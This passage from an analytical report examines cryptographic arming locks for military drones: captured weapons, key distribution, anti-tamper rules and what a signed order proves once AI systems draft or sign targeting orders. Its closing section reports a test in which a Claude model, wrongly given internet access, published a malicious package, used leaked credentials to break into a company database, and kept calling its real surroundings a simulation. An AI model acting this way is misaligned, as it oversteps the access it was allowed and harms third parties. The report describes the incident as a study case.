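| Fire this weapon | Delays it | Little help | Keeps the original lock shut, but not a replacement | Prevents it if the warhead is destroyed |
| Forge orders to other weapons | No help | Limits a stolen key to one weapon | Prevents it if the key is gone in time | Prevents it if the chip is destroyed |
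| Copy the design | No help | No help | Protects only software that is erased too | Makes it harder, though wreckage reveals a lot |
| Learn its weaknesses | No help | No help | Protects only software that is erased too | Makes it harder |

Forged orders could do the most damage, because one captured drone might compromise a whole fleet. Suppose 10,000 drones share one secret key, and the enemy recovers 200 of them with their electronics intact. If the enemy has a one percent chance of extracting the key from each, it has an 87 percent chance of getting the key from at least one. It could then write valid tokens for all 10,000. If each drone had its own key, the enemy would extract two keys on average, and each would work only on a drone it already had.

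An enemy with the shared key could unlock every drone it captured later. It might also use radio to cancel attacks or revive an order the commander had let lapse. The damage would continue until the army replaced the key.

With digital signatures, the danger is capture of the officer's tablet rather than of a drone, because the tablet holds a secret key that can authorize every drone under that officer's command. An army that uses signatures should therefore protect its tablets more carefully than its drones. If two officers had to sign, one captured tablet would not be enough to authorize a drone.

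Some drones will still hold a secret key, perhaps one loaded for a single flight. The lock can keep the key in memory that loses its contents when the battery dies, which works even if the drone is too badly damaged to detect its capture. An explosive self-destruct device, by contrast, usually has to act at the right moment, and the fault that brought the drone down may also have disabled it. Such a device can also injure the soldiers who carry the drone, or a child who finds it.

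A sensor that erases the key when someone opens the casing has a similar problem with false alarms. If rough handling set off one sensor in a hundred, an army with 10,000 drones would have 100 that needed new keys before they could fight.

### Captured drones and their copies

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that had come down largely intact in Iran. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran showed what it called a copy in 2014 and later built several drones with the same flying-wing shape, some of them armed. In February 2018, Israel shot down one of these drones after it entered Israeli airspace.

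The RQ-170 carried no weapons, so it had no warhead to lock. Self-destruction might have kept some of its technology from Iran, but the basic shape was already visible in photographs. The outside of an aircraft is much easier to copy than its sensors or stealth materials, so the Iranian versions' resemblance to the RQ-170 does not show that they perform as well.

The United States has also reverse-engineered an Iranian attack drone, the Shahed-136, to make the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, according to Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*. The Arizona company SpektreWorks first built a target drone that imitated the Shahed, so that troops could practice shooting it down, and then developed LUCAS from that target. Each LUCAS costs about $35,000, and American forces first used them in combat on February 28, 2026, against Iran.

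Even a perfect lock in every Shahed would hardly have slowed development of the American version. That version is a lighter aircraft built by another company, which would have had no use for Iran's codes.

Iran may now have pieces of the American copy. Its army said in October 2026 that it had shot down a LUCAS over the port of Bandar Abbas, and Iranian state media published a photograph of wreckage (DeCamp, 2026, *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*). Iran said it had shot down another in July. The United States had not confirmed the October loss.

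Militaries also lose drones at home. *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a fishing charter off Florida hauled in a drone that appeared to be from the same family as LUCAS, and that Eglin Air Force Base acknowledged losing one. If a drone like that carried a warhead, almost any lock would keep its finders from setting it off through the normal arming circuit.

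Another way to prepare for capture is to put nothing on board that the owner can't risk losing. On September 8, 2026, Iran announced that it had captured a Dive-LD, an American underwater drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. A U.S. Central Command spokesman said the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, had collected no sensitive data, and carried no classified sonar or radar (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). These drones may have cost around $2.5 million each, but they were designed for contested waters, where the navy could expect to lose some (Trevithick, 2026, *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*).

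Central Command had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* predicted that Iran would study the vehicle and try to copy it, though analysts told Reuters they doubted this would give Iran a decisive advantage. The malfunction also shows why self-destruction is hard to rely on. If a fault leaves a vehicle drifting for a day, its owner may be unable to send it any command, including one to self-destruct.

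### Reuse in Ukraine

The Vampire is a large Ukrainian drone that drops bombs and returns. Russian forces have restored more than 170 captured Vampires since January 2025, according to *Что вообще происходит* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The article cites a Russian military technician, identified only by the call sign Voron, who said that many units had captured Vampires lying around. Specialists worked out how to fly them, and the drones now drop anti-tank mines on Ukrainian troops.

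This is one side's account, and the number may be exaggerated. The reuse of the Vampires shows that captors will go to considerable trouble to reuse a drone, at a claimed rate of about nine a month. It doesn't show that Russian technicians can defeat an arming lock, because there is no public evidence that the Vampires had one. If the Russians were dropping their own mines, a lock in the Ukrainian munitions would not have prevented these attacks. To stop this kind of reuse, a lock would have to keep the aircraft from flying or releasing its load, and even then a new flight controller might get around it.

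Replacing a captured weapon's software is often enough to make it usable again. Lenta.ru's news report *Украинские дроны «Баба Яга» перепрошили и выпустили против ВСУ* (2026) describes Russian technicians installing new software on captured heavy bombers and other drones and sending them back against Ukraine. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that both armies also use civilian drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, which usually arrive through third parties and need reprogramming to remove their restrictions. After a cyberattack on a Russian supplier of such software, a specialist said that drones could not receive it without working terminals. The attack may have made reprogramming harder across many units for a time, which a lock in a single drone could not do.

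Ukraine may also have put traps in its own drones. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture* describes malware said to burn out a captured drone's USB port, block new software, or take over the drone and reveal its new operator's location. The evidence was a video and a Reddit post. *Ukraine’s Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) covered the same story that April. If the account is true, the malware makes reuse slower and more dangerous, although a captor can avoid most of these problems by discarding the infected computer.

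Some captors may have little interest in the warhead. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, has confirmed that Russia collects Ukrainian long-range drones that survive a crash. *Росія може використовувати захоплені українські дрони для провокацій у Європі*, an August 2026 report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, says Russia is probably repairing them and could fly them into other European countries to make Ukraine look responsible. A recognizably Ukrainian airframe would be enough for that, even with its warhead locked or missing.

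Ukrainian specialists study Russian drones in return. For *Що бачить російський дрон*, Matyushenko visited a hidden workshop where an electronic warfare unit examines the construction, software and radio frequencies of captured drones almost continuously. A lock that kept the warhead safe might even help such a workshop by reducing the risk of an explosion while technicians inspect the drone.

### Anti-tamper rules and secure chips

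Official US policy on tampering has modest goals. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last changed in December 2020, defines anti-tamper work as engineering "intended to prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information. The dangers it mentions are that an enemy will develop countermeasures, acquire the technology, or alter the system. It does not specifically mention that an enemy might fire a captured weapon or forge orders to other weapons.

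The directive requires protection to be cost-effective and proportionate to the risk. The military services must have anti-tamper features evaluated independently of the program that built them, and officials must confirm that a weapon meets its requirements before export. An arming lock could probably go through the same procedures, but a cheap drone might never be subject to them. DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Pentagon's school for weapons buyers, explains that some programs have no critical program information. The term normally covers capabilities that are unique to the Department of Defense and necessary for American technological superiority, and a drone built from commercial parts may have none.

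In 2004 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that even program managers whose weapons clearly fell under the policy had difficulty identifying which technologies were critical. An arming lock would be simpler in this respect because the parts that need protection are known from the start.

Price is probably not the main obstacle to protecting a key. A secure chip, like the one in a bank card, is a small processor built to hide its keys from anyone who probes it. Basic models cost roughly a dollar in bulk, though testing one for military use and installing it in a separate lock circuit would cost far more.

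The strength of these chips is harder to judge. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from a widely used login device by measuring faint emissions from its secure chip with equipment that cost about $11,000. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels. An intelligence service could easily carry out such an attack, though a soldier in a trench could not.

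A captured chip only has to protect its key for as long as the key is useful. A chip that takes a day to break is strong enough if a drone's key expires after a twenty-minute flight, but far too weak if thousands of drones share a key for a year.

### Is a few days' delay worth the cost?

Suppose an army fits $500 locks to 10,000 drones, for a total of $5 million. The enemy captures 200 of the drones intact, and the locks prevent it from ever reusing 100 of them. The army has spent $50,000 for each drone it kept out of use. A Switchblade 300 probably costs about that much, so the locks might roughly break even on a similar munition. They would be a very poor bargain on a $1,000 drone, because the enemy could replace each one for a fiftieth of what the army spent to deny it.

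A lock that only delays reuse helps even less in a long war. If Russia restores nine Vampires a month and a lock adds three days to each repair, Russia will have on average about one fewer Vampire in service at any time. After the first three days, restored drones will leave the workshop at the same rate as before. The lock would do more if it took enough of the technicians' time that they repaired fewer drones.

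A delay of a few days matters much more when an enemy captures many weapons at once. If a militia overran a depot holding 500 loitering munitions, it could use unlocked ones against the retreating troops that afternoon. If locks delayed their use by three days, the army might be able to retake the depot or bomb it.

An army would fit a lock to an autonomous drone mainly to keep the drone within a commander's current orders, and the lock can do that even if an enemy workshop could remove it in an hour. Only the added cost of protecting the lock against tampering should therefore be weighed against the risk of capture. On a cheap drone that checks signatures and stores no lasting secret, a little resin around the lock is probably the only such protection worth buying.

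Shoulder-fired missiles justify much more protection, because a militia often can't buy a replacement and a single missile can threaten an airliner. But a militia can keep a missile for years, so a lock that delays its use by only a few days would be almost worthless. The lock would have to be tied to a part that the militia can't replace, such as the guidance system, and resist tampering for as long as the missile works.

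## Can keys be supplied to very large fleets?

Before a lock can check a token, someone has to load a key into the weapon, and that key may have to be replaced every few days or weeks. If someone loads the wrong key or misses a replacement, a soldier's weapon will not arm.

For a coded shoulder-fired missile, entering the code would be the easy part. Small Arms Survey listed what the organization behind the code would need:

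- a system for creating and managing keys
- a depot where technicians periodically replace parts that wear out or expire
- equipment for resetting the codes
- a communications link to verify that the user is authorized

### From creation to destruction

A secret key shared by a weapon and an officer's device might pass through these stages.

1. **Creation.** A central office generates a random number and records which weapon will receive it.
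2. **Delivery.** A courier or an encrypted network takes the key to the unit.
3. **Loading.** A technician copies the key into the weapon from a handheld loader.
4. **Use.** The officer's device uses its copy to protect tokens, and the lock uses the other copy to check them.
5. **Replacement.** The unit loads a new key before the old one expires, or sooner if someone loses a copy.
6. **Destruction.** The lock, the loader and the officer's device all erase the old key.

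The last stage is easy to get wrong because each earlier stage can leave a copy behind. American key loaders have an emergency control for deleting their copies. On the Simple Key Loader, a soldier slides back a lid and presses a red button to delete every stored key, according to Crypto Museum. The central office's records are a bigger target because they may contain the keys to every weapon.

Encryption can make keys safer to carry. A 2005 briefing published by NDIA, an American defense industry association, describes the military's move from "red" to "black" keys for GPS receivers. A red key is classified because anyone who obtains it can use it. A black key is encrypted so that only a security module inside the receiver can decrypt it. This makes the key unclassified, so a mechanic can carry it. But the module must already contain the key that decrypts the new one, and someone has to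 load that earlier key securely.

With digital signatures, the officer's tablet can create its own secret key and never release it. Couriers carry only the public key, and losing it reveals no secret. Headquarters still has to confirm that the public key came from the right officer, because otherwise an impostor could register their own.

### Friend-or-foe codes and nuclear codes

Stinger crews wear a box on their belts that identifies friendly aircraft. They already take it back to headquarters every few days for new codes, and a lock could use the same routine. The box can make about 800 queries before its battery needs recharging. The machine that loads the codes needs mains electricity, so it usually stays at headquarters.

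For a unit without such a routine, the trip could take much longer than the loading. A crew half an hour from headquarters would travel for an hour to do a two-minute task.

Nuclear codes also change, usually on a regular schedule, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. A Category D PAL accepts six codes, so headquarters can unlock a group of weapons with a single message.

By the 1990s, the American equipment for managing these codes had accumulated over 30 to 40 years and was becoming hard to maintain. Sandia, the laboratory that designs PALs, began work on its replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes fourteen custom products, nine of them software, with about 160,000 lines of code. The field equipment fits into a small suitcase.

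Kristensen (2005) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* that the system began operating in Europe in November 2001 and had replaced the older equipment for all American users by early 2004. Technicians also had to modify three versions of the B61 bomb. Between October 1998 and September 2003, they installed an encryption device that let a crew change a bomb's code without exposing it.

This was a lot of work for a small stockpile. Kristensen estimated that the United States had about 480 nuclear weapons in Europe, and Sandia had delivered the products for fifty suitcase kits. If all fifty kits served those weapons, there was one kit for about every ten bombs. At that ratio, 100,000 drones would need more than 10,000 kits. The number needed could be far lower, because each nuclear base needs its own equipment even if it has only a few bombs, while a drone depot could use the same kit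 all day.

### The work of loading 100,000 drones

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. The variety may cause as much trouble as the quantity. If each type had its own lock, connector and loading software, a unit that flew ten types would need ten sets of equipment. Sandia's engineers found it frustrating to support several generations of equipment for just a few types of nuclear weapon. An army with hundreds of types of drone would have to require a standard lock module, with one connector and one message format, before manufacturers built the drones.

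Suppose an army keeps 100,000 drones in stock and loads a new secret key into each one every week. At two minutes per drone, the work takes about 3,300 hours a week, which would occupy 83 people full time. Changing the keys every day would take 583 people.

Eighty-three people is not many for an army of that size, but the calculation covers only the time when the loader is connected. The drones may be in crates at hundreds of sites. If finding, unpacking and repacking them brought the total to ten minutes per drone, weekly loading would take 417 people. If technicians missed one drone in 200, then 500 drones would have expired keys by the end of the week, and their crews might not find out until they tried to fly them.

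Loading keys weekly also makes little sense for drones that a unit will soon use up. If an army uses 300,000 drones a month, a stock of 100,000 lasts ten days. Loading keys into the whole stock every week would take about 430,000 loads a month, while loading each drone once, just before launch, would take 300,000.

### Ways to reduce the work

A group key is one secret shared by several weapons, so a single radio message can authorize all of them. The message can also deliver the next key, encrypted with the current one. With groups of 200, headquarters would send 500 messages a week instead of connecting to 100,000 drones individually. This works only for drones that are switched on and within radio range, so it excludes drones stored in crates.

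If the enemy captures one drone and extracts its key, the army has to replace that key in the other 199 drones in its group. If the enemy captures 200 drones scattered at random among the 500 groups, about 165 groups will have lost at least one, so roughly 33,000 drones will need new keys. If the same fleet were divided into groups of 20, about 3,900 drones would need them. Real losses would probably affect fewer groups, because drones from the same unit tend to fly in the same area.

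The army cannot encrypt the replacement key with the old group key, because the enemy may have the old one. It could encrypt a separate copy for each remaining drone, but sending them all would be slow. After losing one drone from a group of 256, the army would need 27 seconds to send the other 255 their 32-byte copies at 2,400 bits per second.

A tree of keys is much faster. Before the drones go into service, the army divides the group into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, down to single drones. Each subset has its own key, and each drone stores the keys of every subset it belongs to. If the enemy captures one drone, headquarters encrypts the new group key once for the half without the captured drone, once for the unaffected quarter in the other half, and so on. These subsets contain 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 drones, which add up to the 255 that remain. The eight copies take less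 than a second to send, but each drone has to store nine keys instead of one.

Digital signatures avoid most of the key loading. A depot installs the same public key in every weapon, and headquarters keeps the matching secret key and uses it to sign certificates. A certificate is a short message stating that a particular officer's public key may authorize certain weapons until a certain date. The officer sends the certificate with the token. The lock checks the certificate with the headquarters public key, then checks the token with the officer's public key from the certificate.

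Nobody has to touch the weapons when a new officer takes over. If 2,000 officers each need a new certificate every week, and each certificate takes two minutes, the work takes about 67 hours a week, which fewer than two full-time people could do. The certificate adds about 116 bytes to the message, and the whole message would take about 0.7 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second.

If an officer loses a tablet, whoever finds it may be able to sign tokens until the certificate expires. Headquarters can broadcast a revocation, but a drone out of contact will not receive it. Short-lived certificates limit this danger, though they also mean an officer cut off from headquarters for more than a week can no longer authorize anything.

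Losing the headquarters key would be far worse. The army would have to install a new public key in all 100,000 drones, and until it finished, the enemy could issue certificates of its own. Even at two minutes per drone, the work would take 3,300 hours. To prepare for this, the depot could install a second public key from the start. Headquarters would keep the matching secret key at another site, disconnected from any network, and use it only to sign a message cancelling the first key.

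**Loading at launch.** If the crew loads a temporary key by cable just before launch, the drone contains no secret key while in storage, and nobody has to visit it every week. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone already takes three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the payload. The engineer could also load the key, and software could nearly automate this step.

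Each launch team would then need a working loader and could not arm its drones without one. A single loader could hold keys for the whole fleet, since 100,000 keys of 16 bytes each take up only 1.6 megabytes, but losing it would be very dangerous. A safer loader would create a new key for each flight and delete it afterward.

| Method | Regular work for 100,000 drones | What one lost key exposes | Main weakness |
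|---|---|---|---|
| Separate secret key in each drone, replaced weekly | 3,300 hours a week | One drone | Central records that contain every key |
| Group keys for 200 drones | 500 radio messages a week | 200 drones | Cannot reach drones that are switched off |
| Certificates for 2,000 officers | 67 hours a week | The drones under one officer, until the certificate expires | The headquarters key |
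| Temporary key loaded at launch | Up to two minutes per flight | One flight | Every launch team needs a loader |

The best choice for cheap drones is probably to combine certificates with loading at launch. The depot would install the headquarters public key once, and the crew would load the officer's certificate, the token and a temporary key together. Group keys suit weapons that stay switched on for long periods, such as munitions a unit has placed on the ground.

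### Keys for military satellite navigation

The American military already supplies keys on this scale for GPS. It has hundreds of thousands of receivers for the encrypted military signals, according to Inside GNSS's *The Empty Field that Wasn’t* (2026), and some kinds of key last only a day. For most of the system's history, couriers distributed the keys and soldiers loaded them by cable. A unit that missed a change lost access to the encrypted signals until someone brought it new keys.

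Preloading keys reduces the number of visits. One older handheld receiver could store six weekly keys, enough for 42 days. The operator could enter a shorter mission length to store fewer keys, so that fewer would be exposed if the receiver were lost.

Satellites can now deliver the next key by radio, encrypted with the current one. The receiver has to be switched on and already hold a valid key, so this method cannot supply the first key. Inside GNSS analyzed 12 million recordings of a 176-bit field in the civilian GPS signal and inferred that the field carries these keys. The evidence is circumstantial. The contents look encrypted, and they began to change about once a day in 2011, the year continuous key delivery by satellite began, according to a military briefing.

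If the inference is correct, the channel is very slow. Each satellite repeats the field every 12.5 minutes, so a drone on a twenty-minute flight would receive it from any one satellite only once or twice. A satellite broadcast could still suit stored weapons if a depot switched them on occasionally to receive new keys.

The method has taken longer to adopt than to build. In early tests, DOT&E found that the receivers' security module, which can accept keys by radio, worked well, but it advised the military services to strongly emphasize making sure that troops used it. The U.S. Marine Corps order *Marine Corps Military Global Positioning System (GPS) Cryptokey Loading Compliance* requires all users to verify that their receivers have keys and to load one security parameter every year. The order suggests that some receivers did not already have their keys.

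A missing key matters less in a GPS receiver than in an arming lock. The receiver falls back on the civilian signal and still shows a position, so its user may not notice. If an army tolerated the same lapses with locks, it would discover them when its weapons failed in combat. The loader should therefore test each lock and show the crew whether it will accept a token, ideally well before launch.

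### What the Spider tests found

The control units for Spider, a remotely fired munition that works only on an operator's command, permanently disable themselves if someone tampers with them. DOT&E's *Spider* reports that 22 of 43 new units did this in a May 2010 trial although nobody had tampered with them. DOT&E attributed the failures to complicated software and safety features. At that rate, an army that issued 10,000 drones with similar protection would lose about 5,100 of them before combat.

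The Army also wanted to use each control unit up to seven times before repair, but only 9 of 30 met this requirement. A platoon that operated 20 units for 60 hours could use up 86 disposable batteries, at a cost of $2,400. The munitions themselves worked well, and soldiers achieved the intended effect in 15 of 16 missions.

DOT&E found that improvements to the software and training made units more likely to meet the requirements in a June 2011 trial, but that soldiers forgot the skills without regular practice. A year later, DOT&E still rated Spider's suitability for field use as poor, partly because of the training, batteries and transport it required.

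An upgraded version did no better. In June 2018 the Army lowered its reliability requirement, according to DOT&E. In a trial that October, the operator's station completed 59 percent of its missions without an essential failure, against a requirement of 91 percent. DOT&E reported that soldiers found the system difficult to use and that their leaders did not trust it. In an earlier test, the station was supposed to run continuously for 30 days, but after 15 it had become too slow to respond effectively to intruders.

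Some of these problems would not affect the lock on an expendable drone. The drone flies only once, so the lock does not have to survive seven uses, and the lock can run on the drone's battery. The false alarms and the loss of trust are more relevant. An officer who expects a lock to fail will look for ways to keep it open, as the Strategic Air Command did with the Minuteman code. A trial of a drone lock should therefore have ordinary soldiers load the keys after several weeks without practice.

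### Weapons that stay in storage for decades

An army that uses up its drones within weeks can put a new cryptographic algorithm into the next production batch. But a missile may stay in storage for twenty years, and its algorithm may no longer be secure by the time a soldier takes it out.

The equipment that loads keys into weapons can also become outdated. The KYK-13, an American key loader, was several decades old and still in wide use in 2009, when the Pentagon chose a replacement. It supported only 90-bit encryption, although the National Security Agency recommended 128 bits for information up to the secret level, according to Route Fifty's *DOD modernizes cryptographic device* (2009). The new loader held up to 40 keys. An army that gave each of 100,000 drones its own key would have to fill such a loader 2,500 times.

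Replacing the cryptography in equipment already in service can take a generation. GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2022) noted that the Pentagon had been working for more than two decades on M-code, a more jam-resistant military GPS signal. Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, officials expected to finish testing M-code receivers for ships and aircraft by 2027. As many as a million pieces of equipment may eventually need M-code receivers.

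The 64-byte signatures are the next to need replacing, because quantum computers may eventually be able to forge them, and there are already deadlines for doing so. Under NSA guidance from 2024, new national security systems, which include weapons, generally have to support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. The military is supposed to phase out equipment that cannot support them by the end of 2030. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed to disallow the older signatures after 2035. A missile built in 2026 with only the older signatures could therefore spend half of a twenty-year storage life with a lock that no longer met the rules.

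The NSA requires the largest of the three versions of ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard, which has signatures of 4,627 bytes. A token with an officer's certificate would be about 11,900 bytes, including two signatures and a 2,592-byte public key. Sending it would take 40 seconds at 2,400 bits per second but a fraction of a second through a cable, which is another reason to load permission at launch. The short tags that renew or cancel an approval in flight could stay almost as they are, because a quantum computer is much less useful for attacking a shared secret key, and a designer can compensate with a longer key.

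A mathematical discovery could also break a signature without a quantum computer, and AI systems now help make such discoveries. A result would threaten the 64-byte signatures only if it gave a practical way to calculate an officer's secret key from the public one, or to forge a signature without the secret key. A result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, might weaken the new signatures without affecting the old ones.

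Many impressive results would affect neither. Suppose a program turned forging a signature into a logic problem with 100,000 yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps. An algorithm that took only 2^(n/log₂n) steps would be a major theoretical advance, but it would still need about 2^6,000 steps for this problem. The best known direct attack on the 64-byte signature takes about 2^128 steps, which is already far beyond any computer.

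A designer could let technicians update the lock's software in case its algorithm is broken while the missile is in storage. An enemy who could forge an update could disable the lock, so updates would need their own signature, preferably one based on a different mathematical problem. Technicians could instead swap the whole lock module at a depot, but sealing the module against thieves also makes it harder for technicians to replace. The simplest option may be to build in both kinds of signature from the start and require both to be valid. The token would be only slightly longer than with ML-DSA alone, and a forger would have to break both.

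## What does a valid code prove when AI systems pass on or issue orders?

A valid digital signature proves that someone or something with access to the secret key signed that exact data. A lock with sound cryptography and the right keys can therefore still open for an attack that no person meant to order.

The signature does not show that a person read the token, that any military vehicles were inside the permitted area, or that the signer had lawful authority. If a general relieves an officer of command at noon and nobody withdraws the officer's certificate, the officer can still sign a valid token at 12:05. A program with access to the key can sign one too, and the lock cannot detect whether a program or a person produced the 64-byte signature.

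Armies had the same problem when staff officers passed on orders by hand. But one officer's mistake usually affects a few orders, while a mistake in one program could affect every order that an army signs.

### One order from sensor to weapon

Suppose a brigade uses AI software to find targets, and an officer signs a token for each attack. The meaning of an order could change at every stage of this process.

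1. **Sensor fusion.** Software combines drone video, radar and soldiers' reports into one map. One drone sees a truck leave an ammunition depot at 13:40, and another sees a similar truck beside a market at 13:52. The software treats them as the same truck.
2. **Target list.** A program rates the truck as 80 percent likely to be military. The list has room only for "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", so the program enters "confirmed".
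3. **Recommendation.** A language model writes a summary for the officer. It reports no civilians nearby but leaves out that the latest picture of the street is twelve minutes old.
4. **Approval.** The officer reads the summary next to a map and approves an attack within 300 meters of the truck.
5. **Signing.** The tablet turns the approval into a token. A software fault replaces the officer's 300 meters with the default radius of 3 kilometers, and the tablet signs the result.
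6. **Weapon.** The lock checks the signature and opens. The token gives the target class as number 4, which meant "military trucks" when the officer signed. A recent update to the drone's software changed it to "all trucks".

The lock would have rejected the token if someone had altered the radius after signing, but it cannot detect the wrong radius that the tablet signed or any of the mistakes that led the officer to approve the attack.

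A designer could guard against the changed class number by adding a fingerprint of the class list, a short number calculated from the list's contents, to the token. The lock would stay shut if the drone's list had a different fingerprint, but the lock would have to rely on the targeting software to report the right list.

Outdated information is harder to catch. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. Their data labeled the school a military facility, reportedly because the data were old. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about the outdated intelligence. The signature on a token with the school's coordinates would have been valid whatever caused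 the mistake.

### Software that coordinates the weapons

In July 2026 CSIS argued in *Defining Autonomy* that the choice of whom to attack is moving from the drone to the software that coordinates many drones. CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that runs only in a command post.

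The main example is Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who send reports through a chatbot. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. The American counterpart, Maven Smart System, became a formal Pentagon program in March 2026. CSIS expects such software to make decisions across the whole attack "eventually", so the CSIS argument is partly a forecast.

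Coordinating software is most useful when it can command any weapon within reach. CSIS wants an Army reconnaissance drone to be able to direct a Navy loitering munition that is closer to the target. If the software also signed the tokens, its key would have to work on both services' weapons, and whoever controlled that key could arm a much larger force.

Coordinating software can also broaden an order that a person gave. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Pentagon policy is unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A token for the formation would still be valid, and software would decide which tanks the token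 covered.

American targeting doctrine may be moving the same way. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a revised version in April without publishing it. A summary of that report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), says that a person initiates each action under the existing procedures, whereas under the new text AI would start some steps under human supervision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that commanders control each engagement.

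The report and the official's reply can both be true. Software that sends a drone to look at one truck instead of another doesn't attack anything, but it influences which truck an officer is later asked to approve as a target. Public documents don't show how far the revision goes. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced that the service's targeting doctrine had incorporated updates from the joint version, including 50 revised definitions, but its short summary does not mention AI.

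### Four ways to connect AI to a lock

The protection a lock gives depends on what the AI system controls.

| Arrangement | What the lock prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts orders and a person signs | AI arming a weapon without a person, and changes after signing | A person who signs whatever the software proposes |
| AI signs under delegated limits | Attacks outside the permitted area and time, or with other weapons | Bad choices within those limits |
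| AI controls the key server | Only what the lock's own fixed rules forbid | Valid orders from officers who do not exist |
| AI controls only the display | AI arming a weapon without a person | A person who signs because of a false picture |

Headquarters can issue a certificate to a program's key just as it does to an officer's. If the certificate covers twelve munitions in one valley for forty minutes, then at worst the program can use it to attack twelve wrong targets in that valley. The certificate should list the munitions individually. A limit of "at most twelve attacks" would not work, because a lock cannot count the tokens that other drones have accepted.

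**The key server** registers officers and issues their certificates. An AI system that controlled it could certify an officer who doesn't exist, or two such officers if the locks required two signatures. In a similar attack in 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. Browsers accepted them because DigiNotar's signature was genuine.

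The arming lock's built-in rules, such as a six-hour maximum for any token, would then be the only safeguard left. But an army does not need AI to issue the certificates, because a few clerks could do it on a computer with no network connection.

An AI system that controls what an officer sees may not need a key to get an order authorized. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the hackers had altered the web page where staff reviewed transfers. Several people approved what looked like a routine transfer, and all their signatures were valid.

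A person who relies on a display can still refuse to sign an order, phone the unit in the valley or ask for another drone to look. An AI system that controls the key server can bypass these checks. But the program that drafts an order often also supplies the information the person uses to judge it, so a human signature may add less protection than the first row of the table suggests.

### Approvals that take seconds

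The best-known account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

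The Israeli army replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to independently verify that each target met the legal definitions.

The two accounts conflict, and no approval records are public. If Abraham's sources are right, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of those mistakes. An arming lock would have accepted every approval, but its records could help show how long the officers took over each one.

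American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in an earlier demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people split 1,000 targets and did nothing else for a twelve-hour shift, each person would have about 14 minutes per target. The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public.

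The pace may increase further with tools built from AI agents, such as the one Tucker (2026) describes in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said humans would always make the final decision to shoot. But SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that people tend to defer to a machine's advice and may come to approve it passively. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September 2026.

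### Models that discounted evidence of a real target

An AI system that signs its own tokens has to judge whether its authority covers the situation. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

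The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

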